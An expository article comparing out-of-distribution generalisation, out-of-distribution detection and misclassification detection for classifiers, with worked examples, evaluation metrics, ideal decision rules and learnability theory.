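# Out-of-distribution generalisation, out-of-distribution detection and misclassification detection: how the three problems differ

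## Three questions about one classifier

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list. Developers train it on examples whose classes they know, then measure its accuracy on fresh inputs from the same distribution as the training data, called in-distribution (ID) inputs. In use, the classifier also receives two other kinds of input. Shifted inputs, such as images from a hospital's new scanner, look different from the training data but still belong to a class on the list. New-class inputs belong to no class on the list. Researchers call both kinds "out-of-distribution" (OOD).

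Three research problems arise from this situation. OOD generalisation means classifying shifted inputs correctly. OOD detection means telling ID inputs from inputs outside the training distribution, which in most work are inputs from new classes. Misclassification detection, also called failure prediction, means telling a given classifier's wrong predictions from its right ones. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) observe in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that papers on the two detection problems tend to open by stating nearly the same purpose, which is to catch the failures a classifier may make silently on unfamiliar data. The tests in these papers differ a good deal.

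### Four photographs

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on photographs of cats and dogs, so its only possible outputs are "cat" and "dog". It is then given four pictures: a clear cat, a cat that looks very much like a dog, a cat in heavy snow, and an aeroplane.

The clear picture of a cat is an ID input, and the classifier outputs "cat". An OOD detector and a misclassification detector both succeed if they accept the picture. It does not test OOD generalisation, because ordinary test accuracy already covers such pictures.

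The dog-like cat is also an ID input, provided the training photographs included odd-looking cats as well as typical ones. If the classifier outputs "dog", an OOD detector should still accept the picture because it comes from the training distribution, but a misclassification detector should reject it because the label is wrong.

If the training photographs contained little snow, the third picture is a shifted input. The classifier succeeds at OOD generalisation if it outputs "cat". A misclassification detector should accept the output if it is "cat" and reject it if it is "dog". Researchers have not agreed on what an OOD detector should do with such pictures. Some want it to accept them, a few want it to reject them, and most benchmarks don't include any.

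The classifier must label the aeroplane "cat" or "dog", and both are wrong. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* and write that the model has "no hope" of a correct label. More photographs of cats and dogs or a larger network would not help, because "aeroplane" is not one of the available labels. An OOD detector succeeds by rejecting the picture. A misclassification detector should also reject it, whichever label the classifier gave it.

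The snowy cat is different because its right answer is on the list, so a better classifier may find it. Averly and Chao (2023) likewise say in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* that a classifier can never be right about an input from a new class, while its success on shifted inputs depends on the severity of the shift and the classifier's robustness. However, *Expecting The Unexpected* (2023) points to shifts in which the labels come from the training set but no classification counts as correct. A photograph of a cat and a dog side by side would presumably be an example.

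The table below divides cases by the kind of input and by whether the prediction is correct, as Averly and Chao do, and shows what counts as success in each problem.

| Input | Prediction | Example | OOD generalisation | OOD detection | Misclassification detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | Right | Clear cat, "cat" | Outside the test | Credit for accepting | Credit for accepting |
| ID | Wrong | Dog-like cat, "dog" | Outside the test | Credit for accepting | Credit for rejecting |
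| Shifted | Right | Snowy cat, "cat" | Credit | Usually outside the test; no agreed answer | Credit for accepting |
| Shifted | Wrong | Snowy cat, "dog" | No credit | Usually outside the test; no agreed answer | Credit for rejecting |
| New-class | Right | Cannot occur | – | – | – |
| New-class | Wrong | Aeroplane, either label | Outside the test | Credit for rejecting | Credit for rejecting |

The last column follows from the definition of the problem. But in practice, Jaeger and colleagues found that research on misclassification detection has almost always used ID test sets, which cover only the first two rows.

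Misclassification detection should flag the dog-like cat because the classifier gets it wrong, but OOD detection should accept it because cats are a known class. Both should flag the aeroplane. If a classifier made no errors on ID inputs and received no shifted inputs, its wrong predictions would be exactly those on new-class inputs, and the two detection problems would coincide. Real classifiers do make errors on ID inputs, and a method scores better on the usual test for OOD detection if it accepts those inputs, though researchers disagree about whether it should.

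### From logits to a threshold

A neural network classifier ends in one number per class, the logit. A larger logit means more support for that class. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose the classifier gives the clear cat logits of 5 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". The softmax then gives "cat" a probability of 0.98. For the dog-like cat, the logits are 1.4 for "cat" and 1.8 for "dog", which gives "dog" a probability of 0.60. These two values are the pictures' maximum softmax probabilities (MSPs), meaning the probabilities of their top classes.

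Suppose the classifier gives the aeroplane logits of 0.5 for "cat" and 3.5 for "dog". Its MSP is then 0.95. The probabilities for "cat" and "dog" must sum to one, which leaves no share for "neither", and with two classes they depend only on the gap between the logits. That gap can be wide if the aeroplane happens to contain features that separate dogs from cats. MSP measures uncertainty about which known label is correct, which Li and colleagues distinguish from uncertainty about whether the input comes from the training distribution at all.

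A score is any number that a method computes for each input, and MSP is the simplest one in common use. The system rejects a prediction when its score is below a threshold, perhaps by passing the picture to a person. With a threshold of 0.9 on MSP, the system accepts the clear cat and the aeroplane and rejects the dog-like cat. Two of these three decisions are correct for misclassification detection, and one is correct for OOD detection.

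### How researchers measure success

Researchers measure OOD generalisation by the classifier's accuracy on a test set of shifted inputs. Accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly, so measuring it requires neither a score nor a threshold.

Both kinds of detection are commonly evaluated with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of one group that the system accepts against the share of the other that it accepts, as the threshold changes. The area is the probability that the score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Random scores give 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. For OOD detection the groups are ID and OOD inputs, and for misclassification detection they are right and wrong predictions. The formula is the same for both, so an AUROC of 93% is hard to interpret without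 knowing which groups were compared.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. A detector can have a high AUROC and still have a poor FPR95 on the same data. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tried to separate its test images from image patches taken from another collection, Tiny ImageNet. With MSP as the score, AUROC was 95.3%, but FPR95 was 34.7%, so the system accepted about one outside image in three. Their method, ODIN, rescales the logits and slightly alters each image before scoring it, and it cut FPR95 to 4.3%. They tuned its settings on held-out images from the same outside collection, which a deployed system would rarely have, although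 they report that the choice of tuning images seems to matter little.

The 95% in FPR95 normally refers to all ID inputs, including those the classifier gets wrong. Averly and Chao instead set their threshold on correctly classified ID inputs, so that their FPR95 does not depend on accepting misclassified ones.

The remaining measures come from selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline to answer. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers. Selective risk is its error rate on those:

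$$\text{selective risk} = \frac{\text{wrong predictions accepted}}{\text{all predictions accepted}}$$

In this small example, classifiers A and B give five photographs of cats and dogs the same five MSPs. Lowering the threshold admits one more photograph at a time.

| MSP of the photograph admitted | Coverage | A's answer | A's selective risk | B's answer | B's selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
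| 0.99 | 20% | Right | 0 | Right | 0 |
| 0.95 | 40% | Right | 0 | Right | 0 |
| 0.90 | 60% | Wrong | 0.33 | Wrong | 0.33 |
| 0.70 | 80% | Right | 0.25 | Wrong | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 100% | Wrong | 0.40 | Wrong | 0.60 |

AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. For A it is the average of 0, 0, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.40, or about 0.20. For B it is about 0.29.

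AUROC ranks the two classifiers in the opposite order. A has three right answers and two wrong ones, which makes six pairs. The right answer has the higher MSP in five of them, so A's AUROC is 83%. Both of B's right answers score above all its wrong ones, so its AUROC is 100%. B looks like the better detector only because it got wrong a low-scoring example that A got right, and the low score makes that mistake easy to detect. Jaeger and colleagues object to AUROC as the sole measure of misclassification detection for this reason. They recommend AURC, which reflects both the classifier's accuracy and the ranking of its answers. However, a single AURC figure does not show whether a poor result comes from the accuracy or the ranking.

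### Where the problems came from

Jaeger and colleagues trace the option to decline an answer to work by Chow in 1957. In deep learning, the two detection problems were introduced together. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) asked whether one can predict if a trained classifier will err on a given test example, and whether one can predict if the example comes from a different distribution than the training data. They tried MSP on both problems. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits their paper with coining the phrase "out-of-distribution detection".

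On CIFAR-10, MSP separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 93%, and CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95%. The gap between the two tasks was wider on text. For a classifier of film reviews, AUROC was 82% for errors and 95% for reviews of other products. For a classifier of newsgroup posts, the order reversed, with 89% for errors and 75% for posts on subjects that the researchers had withheld from training. In these tests, which used small models from 2016 and a handful of datasets, the score for one task was a poor guide to the score for the other.

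Hendrycks and Gimpel also warned against reading MSP as the probability of being right. The CIFAR-10 classifier's wrong answers had an average MSP of 80%, and a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average of 91%. Real digits mostly scored even higher, so MSP was still useful for ranking inputs, with an AUROC of 90% for noise against digits.

Later work treated the two detection problems separately. Liang and colleagues concentrated on OOD detection and left the classifier's predictions on ID images unchanged. By 2022, Jaeger and colleagues described separate fields, each with its own measures and baselines, and methods with strong technical similarities that had never been compared with each other.

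Research on robustness to distribution shift also developed separately. Its benchmarks change the inputs but keep the classes, using, for example, blurred or noisy images, tissue slides from other hospitals, or animals of breeds absent from training. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) place domain generalisation and domain adaptation in this area. Both aim to predict accurately when the input distribution changes at test time but no new classes appear. Domain adaptation also uses a few training samples from the new setting.

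### One phrase for several kinds of input

Because of these separate histories, "out-of-distribution" has several meanings. Farquhar and Gal, in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, argue that this ambiguity risks leading people to believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when they have done so only in limited cases. They criticise the standard definition, which requires only a difference in distribution, and distinguish four types of OOD data: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions.

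The founding paper, by Hendrycks and Gimpel, already counted both new-class inputs and shifted inputs as OOD. Its OOD inputs for a CIFAR-10 classifier included scenes that were meant to lie outside the ten classes. For a classifier of film reviews, they included product reviews, which were still favourable or unfavourable, so the classifier could have labelled them correctly.

Researchers now distinguish semantic shift, where new classes appear, from covariate shift, where the input changes but the label stays the same, yet "OOD" still covers both. In OOD generalisation it refers to shifted inputs, and in mainstream OOD detection to inputs from new classes, so the two sets do not overlap. Yang and colleagues defend the mainstream reading for most tasks but allow exceptions, such as a medical imaging system that may need to reject anything that departs from its training data. *Full-Spectrum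 Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), by contrast, calls for systems that accept shifted inputs of known classes and reject inputs from new ones. *Expecting The Unexpected* adds a use that does not depend on correctness, since an operator may want to flag computer-generated images even when the classifier labels them correctly.

*ImageNet-OOD* (2023), a paper on what current detectors respond to, describes another definition, under which an image is in-distribution if the model classifies it correctly and out-of-distribution otherwise. The dog-like cat would then be out-of-distribution however many such cats the training set contained, and would become in-distribution once a better classifier got it right.

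## What each problem asks for, and the ideal rule for each

The three problems are easier to tell apart when each is written as a loss to minimise. They differ in which mistakes count towards the loss and in what the developer can choose.

In OOD generalisation the developer chooses the classifier, $f$. Its risk under a distribution $P$ of inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ is its error rate there:

$$R_P(f) = P(f(X) \neq Y)$$

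Ordinary training aims for a low risk under a single distribution. OOD generalisation replaces it with a family $\mathcal{P}$ of possible test distributions, and the developer minimises either the average risk over the family or the highest risk in it. The worst-case version is

$$\min_f \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; R_P(f)$$

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) is a worst-case training method. The developer divides the training data into groups, for example by hospital, and training minimises the loss on the group where it is highest. Invariant risk minimisation also needs data from several settings. It looks for features of the input on which the same classifier is best in every setting.

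In OOD detection the developer chooses a rule $g$, which accepts an input when $g(x) = 1$ and rejects it when $g(x) = 0$. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, give its risk as

$$R_{\text{ood}}(g) = \pi \, P_{\text{in}}(g(X) = 0) + (1 - \pi) \, P_{\text{out}}(g(X) = 1)$$

where $\pi$ is the share of ID inputs among all inputs. The first term counts ID inputs that the rule rejects, and the second counts OOD inputs that it accepts. The classifier $f$ does not appear in the formula, so its mistakes make no difference to this risk.

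In misclassification detection the classifier is already fixed, and the developer chooses a rule for accepting or rejecting its answers. The risk that Zhu and colleagues use amounts to

$$R_{\text{mis}}(g) = c \, P_{\text{in}}(g(X) = 0) + P_{\text{in}}(f(X) \neq Y \text{ and } g(X) = 1)$$

An accepted error costs 1 and a rejection costs $c$, a number between 0 and 1. This definition covers ID inputs only.

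Because $f$ appears in this last formula, retraining the classifier changes which inputs the rule should reject. For example, once a new version classifies the dog-like cat correctly, a misclassification detector should accept the picture, while the right decision for an OOD detector stays the same.

### An example with one measurement

Suppose a sensor gives one reading, $x$, for each object. Readings from class A follow a normal distribution with mean −2 and standard deviation 1, written N(−2, 1). Readings from class B follow N(2, 1), and the two classes are equally common. Readings from a new class, absent from training, follow N(8, 1).

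The best classifier for A and B outputs "A" for readings below 0 and "B" for readings above 0. It is right on 97.7% of ID inputs. The remaining 2.3% are A objects with readings above 0 and B objects with readings below 0.

The posterior probability of a class is its probability once the reading is known. For class B it is

$$P(B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4x}}$$

which gives 0.5 at a reading of 0 and 0.98 at a reading of 1. At a reading of 8 it differs from 1 by about one part in $10^{14}$, although such a reading almost certainly came from the new class.

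The ID density, $p_{\text{in}}(x)$, measures how common ID readings are near $x$. Here it is the average of the two bell curves, with peaks near −2 and 2 and a dip at 0.

### The density ratio

The ideal rule for OOD detection follows from comparing two costs at each reading. Rejecting everything at reading $x$ loses the ID inputs there, in proportion to $\pi \, p_{\text{in}}(x)$. Accepting everything lets in the OOD inputs, in proportion to $(1 - \pi) \, p_{\text{out}}(x)$. The rule takes the cheaper option, so it accepts when

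$$\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{out}}(x)} > \frac{1 - \pi}{\pi}$$

If half of all inputs come from the new class, the right-hand side is 1, and the rule in the example rejects readings above 4.88. It then rejects about 0.1% of ID inputs and accepts about 0.1% of new-class inputs. If only one input in ten is new, the cut-off rises to 5.25, because any given reading is now more likely to come from an ID input.

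The share of new inputs changes the threshold but not the order in which the ratio ranks inputs. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, to this problem. By this lemma, no score accepts fewer OOD inputs than the ratio does while rejecting the same share of ID inputs. The ratio therefore also gives the highest possible AUROC.

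A developer who has examples of both ID inputs and outliers does not need to estimate either density. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, prove that the density ratio ranks inputs in the same order as the probability $p(\text{in} \mid x)$, and an ideal binary classifier trained to tell ID inputs from outliers outputs that probability. But the training outliers would have to follow the same distribution as the outliers that appear in use, which the developer usually does not know.

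Many methods therefore use the ID density alone and reject inputs where it is low. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that this is equivalent to assuming that outliers are spread evenly over the input space, since a constant $p_{\text{out}}$ does not affect the ranking. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* shows the same for AUROC, extending an earlier result by Bishop.

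In the sensor example, this shortcut does little harm. A density rule with the same upper cut-off also rejects A objects with readings below −4.88, but these are only another 0.1% of ID inputs. The density rule would also be useful if another class turned up with very low readings. It rejects a reading of −10, whereas the density-ratio rule accepts it because class A, though unlikely to produce such a reading, is still far more likely to do so than a class centred on 8.

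The assumption that outliers are evenly spread is much less reasonable for images. Sampling evenly from all possible images produces pictures of random pixels, and Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that learning to tell certain natural images from random pixels provides little information about natural images of other classes.

Density also depends on the scale used to measure the input. Stretching part of the number line lowers the ID density there, but it lowers the OOD density by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The 2025 paper on latent diffusion models defends density by arguing that outliers are evenly spread in some representations of the data, which makes density the ideal score in those representations. Without examples of outliers, a developer could not directly check whether a given representation has this property.

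Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, regard the ratio as the principled method and object to treating it as a repair for faulty density scores. They say the substantive differences between successful approaches lie in how each constructs the second dataset, which stands in for the outliers.

### Chow's rule

Misclassification detection calls for a different comparison. Rejecting an answer costs $c$. Accepting it costs the probability that it is wrong. The ideal rule therefore rejects the classifier's answer at $x$ when

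$$P(Y = f(x) \mid x) < 1 - c$$

If the classifier always outputs the most probable class, the left-hand side is the top posterior, and the result is Chow's rule, which rejects when the top posterior is low. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works out an example with two classes and a rejection cost of 0.2, in which the rule rejects whenever the posterior of either class lies between 0.2 and 0.8. The rule accepts any input whose top posterior is above 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96.

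For the sensor, this means rejecting readings between −0.35 and 0.35. The rule rejects 4.0% of ID inputs, and the error rate falls from 2.3% on all ID inputs to 1.0% on those it accepts. About two thirds of the rejected answers were correct, and the rule still accepts about 40% of the errors. Unlimited data would not fix either problem, because some A objects give a reading of 1 and cannot be distinguished from B objects with the same reading.

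Zhu and colleagues state Chow's rule with the true top posterior, which is correct only for a classifier that always picks the most probable class. Suppose a badly trained classifier switches from "A" to "B" at a reading of 1. At 0.9 it outputs "A", although the true posterior of B is 0.97. Their rule would accept this answer because the top posterior is high, even though the answer is wrong 97% of the time. A rule based on the probability of the answer given, here 0.03, would reject it. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) expresses the rule through the conditional risk, the model's expected loss at a given input, which also covers imperfect classifiers.

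The true posterior is unknown, so a developer has to estimate it or find a score that ranks inputs in the same order. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) proposes learning such a score on top of a trained classifier. The developer can then trade coverage against selective risk by moving the threshold, whereas methods that build the rejection cost into training require retraining whenever that cost changes.

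### Where the two ideal rules disagree

The table applies both rules to four readings, with a rejection cost of 0.2 for Chow's rule and equal numbers of ID and new-class inputs for the density ratio.

| Reading | Top posterior | ID density | Density ratio | Chow's rule | Density-ratio rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.054 | $10^{13}$ | Reject | Accept |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.12 | $10^{10}$ | Accept | Accept |
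| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.20 | $3 \times 10^{7}$ | Accept | Accept |
| 8 | 1.00 | $3 \times 10^{-9}$ | $8 \times 10^{-9}$ | Accept | Reject |

At a reading of 0, the classifier does no better than chance at telling A from B, although the object is almost certainly one of the two. Its confidence is highest at 8, where the object is almost certainly neither. Each rule gives the correct answer to its own problem at both readings.

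The disagreement is just as strong over the whole range of inputs. The next table gives each score's AUROC on each problem, calculated from the distributions in the example.

| Score | Right against wrong answers, ID inputs | ID against new-class inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Top posterior | 96% | Practically 0% |
| Density ratio | 50% | Practically 100% |
| ID density | 88% | Practically 100% |

The top posterior rises with distance from 0, so it ranks nearly every new-class input above nearly every ID input. Reversing that ranking would detect new-class inputs better. The density ratio falls steadily as the reading rises, but right and wrong answers are both spread symmetrically around 0, so the ratio separates them no better than chance.

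The ID density does fairly well on both problems because the classifier's errors are concentrated in the dip in density between the two classes. The top posterior is still better at detecting errors. For example, a reading of 4 has a lower density than a reading of 0, but the classifier is almost certainly right at 4.

These results depend on where the new class lies. If it followed N(0, 1), halfway between A and B, the density ratio would be lowest at 0 and rise with distance on either side. The top posterior would then rank inputs in the same order as the ratio and would be the ideal score for both problems. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the same point with two bell curves, where unfamiliar inputs fall both between the known classes and beyond them. They say MSP is a strong baseline for both kinds of detection because it detects the inputs between the classes, but it misses those beyond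 them.

### What common scores estimate

MSP is the network's estimate of the top posterior, so it approximates the quantity in Chow's rule. If a network overstates its confidence but still ranks the inputs in the right order, the developer can correct for this by raising the threshold.

The energy score is an attempt to get closer to the density without training a separate model. In the version where higher means more familiar, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, compute it from the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ as

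$$-E(x) = \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}$$

which is slightly above the largest logit when one logit dominates. The logarithm of MSP equals the largest logit minus this score. MSP therefore discards the overall level of the logits, which Liu and colleagues argue carries information about whether an input is familiar. They give the example of a network trained on CIFAR-10 that assigned an MSP of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 to a photograph of a house number. The energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

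Across six out-of-distribution datasets, replacing MSP with the energy score lowered the same kind of network's average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%, and AUROC fell on two of the six datasets.

Liu and colleagues describe the score as theoretically aligned with the density of the inputs. They argue that a standard formula turns energies into a density, and that training lowers the energy of the training inputs. The sensor example shows a gap in this argument. A network with logits $-(x+2)^2/2$ for A and $-(x-2)^2/2$ for B has the correct posteriors, and its energy score equals the logarithm of the ID density plus a constant. The score is −1.3 at a reading of 0 and −18 at a reading of 8, so the new class stands out.

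A network with logits $-2x$ and $2x$ has the same posteriors at every reading, and so the same training loss. Its energy score is 0.7 at a reading of 0 and 16 at a reading of 8, which makes the new class look more familiar than anything in the training data. Ordinary training gives no reason to prefer either network, so we need experiments to find out whether a real network's energy follows the density.

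The link is firmer when training includes outliers. Liu and colleagues also fine-tune networks to have low energy on ID inputs and high energy on many outside images. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that the ideal result of this training ranks inputs by $p(\text{in} \mid x)$, and so by the density ratio, where $p_{\text{out}}$ is the distribution of the training outliers.

Outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when it receives an outlier, has a different ideal result. According to Bitterwolf and colleagues, its MSP becomes

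$$p(\text{in} \mid x) \left[ \max_y p(y \mid x, \text{in}) - \frac{1}{K} \right] + \frac{1}{K}$$

This score combines the quantities from both ideal rules, as do rules designed to reject errors and new classes together. If the outliers in training came from the sensor's new class, the ideal classifier would have an MSP of almost exactly 0.5 at readings of both 0 and 8. A low threshold on that score would reject both the guess at 0 and the new object at 8 without distinguishing them, and a test of OOD detection would count the rejection at 0 as a mistake. The difference may matter less in practice, since Bitterwolf and colleagues found that all these methods performed similarly when trained in the same way.

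Mahalanobis distance approaches the density through the network's features, the numbers that its last hidden layer passes on to compute the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fit a normal distribution to the features $h(x)$ of each class. Each class $k$ has its own mean $\mu_k$, and all share one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how the features spread and vary together. The score is

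$$M(x) = -\min_k \; (h(x) - \mu_k)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_k)$$

The score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean, negated so that higher means more familiar. The matrix makes a given distance count for less in directions where the features vary a lot. Up to scale and a constant, the score is the logarithm of the density under the nearest class. If the sensor reading is the only feature, the score is −4 at a reading of 0 and −36 at a reading of 8.

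This method suits the sensor example because its classes are normal with equal spread. Lee and colleagues justify the assumption for neural networks by noting that normal classes with a shared covariance lead to posteriors of the softmax form, so the features of a softmax classifier "might" be distributed in this way. Other distributions lead to the same form, however, so using a softmax classifier does not guarantee normal features. Their experiments gave the assumption some support. With a network trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers as outliers, AUROC rose from 89.9% with MSP to 93.9% with the Mahalanobis score. It reached 99.1% when they also altered each image slightly before scoring it and combined scores from several layers, using validation samples to weight the layers.

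The Mahalanobis score can only measure distances between features the network has learned. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then tried to detect dogs. The score had an AUROC of 54%, barely above chance. The network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, and its features for the two overlapped heavily.

Even when a network's features are useful, they don't determine which directions in feature space matter for detecting OOD images. For four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, Li and colleagues raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average by keeping only the most relevant directions. They needed the OOD images to choose those directions, and for one network they examined closely, the directions that improved detection on one outside collection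 made it worse on others. This is to be expected from the density ratio, because the best score depends on $p_{\text{out}}$ and the Mahalanobis score contains no estimate of it.

### A sensor fault

Now suppose that a fault adds 3 to every reading. The objects and their correct labels stay the same, but readings from A now follow N(1, 1) and readings from B follow N(5, 1). The classifier still switches from "A" to "B" at 0, so it gets almost every B right but only 16% of the As. Its accuracy drops from 97.7% to 57.9%.

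A typical A used to give a reading of −2 and now gives 1. The classifier classifies it as a B with 98% confidence. The reading also looks ordinary, since the ID density at 1 is more than twice the density at 0. Neither ideal rule for the original problem rejects it.

Over all the faulty readings, Chow's rule helps little and the density-ratio rule does harm. Chow's rule, with the same cut-offs as before, rejects about 8% of inputs, and 41% of the answers it accepts are wrong, compared with 42% if the system accepted everything. The density-ratio rule still rejects readings above 4.88. It now rejects about 55% of the Bs, all of which the classifier labels correctly, and accepts almost every mislabelled A, so the error rate among accepted answers rises to 58%.

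Researchers often call a change like this fault a covariate shift, because it doesn't change any object's label. In the strict statistical sense, covariate shift means that the distribution of inputs changes while $P(Y \mid X)$, the probability of each label given the input, stays fixed. The fault does change this probability. An object with a reading of 1 was a B with probability 0.98 before the fault, but is an A with probability 0.9997 after it.

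The distinction affects whether a developer can recover lost accuracy by moving the cut-off. Suppose a new site sends more objects with readings close to 0, but an object with any given reading is as likely to be a B as before. This is covariate shift in the strict sense. Accuracy falls because more cases are ambiguous, but 0 is still the best cut-off. After the fault, the best cut-off is 3, and using it restores accuracy to 97.7%.

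A single classifier cannot do that well with both healthy and faulty sensors. A cut-off of 3 would give only 57.9% accuracy on healthy ones. The best worst-case cut-off is 1.5, halfway between the ideal cut-offs for the two kinds of sensor, and it gives 84.6% accuracy on either kind. Group DRO is meant to find this compromise when the training data include both kinds as labelled groups. Compared with the ideal cut-off for healthy sensors, the compromise raises accuracy on faulty sensors by almost 27 percentage points and lowers it on healthy ones by 13.

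### What ID data alone can teach

The ideal rules contain quantities the developer must learn from data. For misclassification detection on ID inputs, ordinary labelled data are enough in principle. The developer can run the fixed classifier on examples held back from training, mark each answer right or wrong, and fit a score to the marks. In practice, as Zhu and colleagues point out, deep networks often label nearly all their training examples correctly, so the training set contains few errors to learn from.

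OOD detection is harder because the ratio includes $p_{\text{out}}$, and the training data contain no examples from it. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues study whether any algorithm can overcome this. The algorithm receives only labelled ID examples and must both classify ID inputs and reject OOD ones. They call the problem learnable for a family of ID and OOD distribution pairs if, as the number of examples grows, some algorithm's expected risk approaches the lowest risk achievable with the available rules, at a rate that holds for every pair in the family.

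No algorithm succeeds if the family contains all possible pairs, unless the available rules are too trivial to matter. This is because the two distributions in a pair can overlap, meaning that both can produce the same inputs. In the sensor example, the ideal cut-off is 4.88 if half the inputs are new and 5.25 if a tenth are, although the ID data are the same in both cases. Fang and colleagues prove that when the rules are based on neural networks, there is a single ID class, and the share of new inputs is unknown, one overlapping pair is enough to make the problem unlearnable.

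A detector can perform well even when the problem is "not learnable". Using 4.88 when the right cut-off is 5.25 raises the total share of wrong decisions from about 0.06% to 0.10%. By the theorem, a gap of this kind will not shrink to zero however much ID data the developer collects. For other pairs the loss is severe. For example, no detector could tell a new class from class B if both followed N(2, 1).

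Ruling out overlap is not enough to make the problem learnable either. Fang and colleagues consider a set of rules that can reject any given input, can accept unlimited numbers of inputs, and has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of the set's flexibility. A finite VC dimension normally guarantees learnability in ordinary supervised learning, but here the problem remains unlearnable over the family of all non-overlapping pairs.

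They also find conditions under which learning works. For sufficiently large networks and non-overlapping pairs, OOD detection is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images formally meet this condition, but even a small CIFAR-10 picture can take about $10^{7398}$ forms, and the theorem does not give the number of examples needed. For families with finitely many ID distributions on a bounded input space, learning is possible if and only if, for each ID distribution, a single rule can come arbitrarily close to both the best ID performance and the best OOD performance against every OOD distribution the family pairs with it.

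A clear gap between ID and OOD inputs also helps detection, as when the ID data are handwritten digits and the outliers are photographs of textures. When outliers resemble the ID data, such as CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 classifier, Fang and colleagues say it is an open question whether detection is feasible. They conclude that we should not expect any detector to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, think these results look unnecessarily pessimistic, given that detectors do reasonably well on many benchmarks, so they relax the definition of learnability. Uniform learnability requires one sample size that is enough for every pair in the family, whereas non-uniform learnability lets the algorithm keep drawing examples until it has enough, and the number may depend on the distribution it faces. They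 ignore the ID class labels, allow any accept-or-reject rule, and concentrate on families where some rule makes no mistakes. The algorithm knows the family but not which pair it faces.

Their main results are as follows.

| Assumption about the ID and OOD distributions | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| They do not overlap | No | No |
| A gap of known size separates them | Yes | If the ID region also has a known size limit |
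| No overlap, and one of the densities changes smoothly | Yes | If the ID region also has a known size limit |
| No overlap, and the ID region is convex (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
| No overlap, the ID region is convex, and ID inputs have a density | Yes | No |

The proof for the first row is a stronger negative result than the one by Fang and colleagues, because it holds even for non-uniform learning and without any limit on the rules. Suppose that ID inputs can take any value between 0 and 1 except one, and that every OOD input has the excluded value. A perfect rule exists, but a learner cannot tell from any finite set of ID examples which value is excluded, because infinitely many values are missing from any finite sample. The rules needed here have a VC dimension of 1, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension would be enough whenever a perfect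 rule exists. Over the whole non-overlapping family, no algorithm can guarantee an expected risk below $\alpha(1 - \alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the share of OOD inputs. This bound is 25% when half the inputs are OOD.

A simple algorithm underlies the second row. Suppose that ID readings from the sensor always fall between −5 and 4.5, that new-class readings never fall below 6, and that the developer knows the gap between the two ranges is more than 1. The detector can accept any reading within a distance of 1 from some training example. It will never accept a new-class reading, and it will reject fewer ID readings as training examples accumulate. On a number line, a few dozen well-placed examples are enough to cover the ID range. The number needed to cover a region grows very quickly with the number of dimensions, so the guarantee is far weaker for images.

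The smoothness condition in the third row works for a similar reason. If the ID density cannot change abruptly, it must already be low near the edge of the ID region, so few ID inputs lie close to the OOD inputs and rejecting them causes few errors. The condition therefore resolves some of the difficult cases without a gap. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties like these, but they leave open how existing methods relate to their algorithms. The developer would also need other grounds for assuming a gap or smoothness, since ID examples alone cannot confirm where the outliers will fall.

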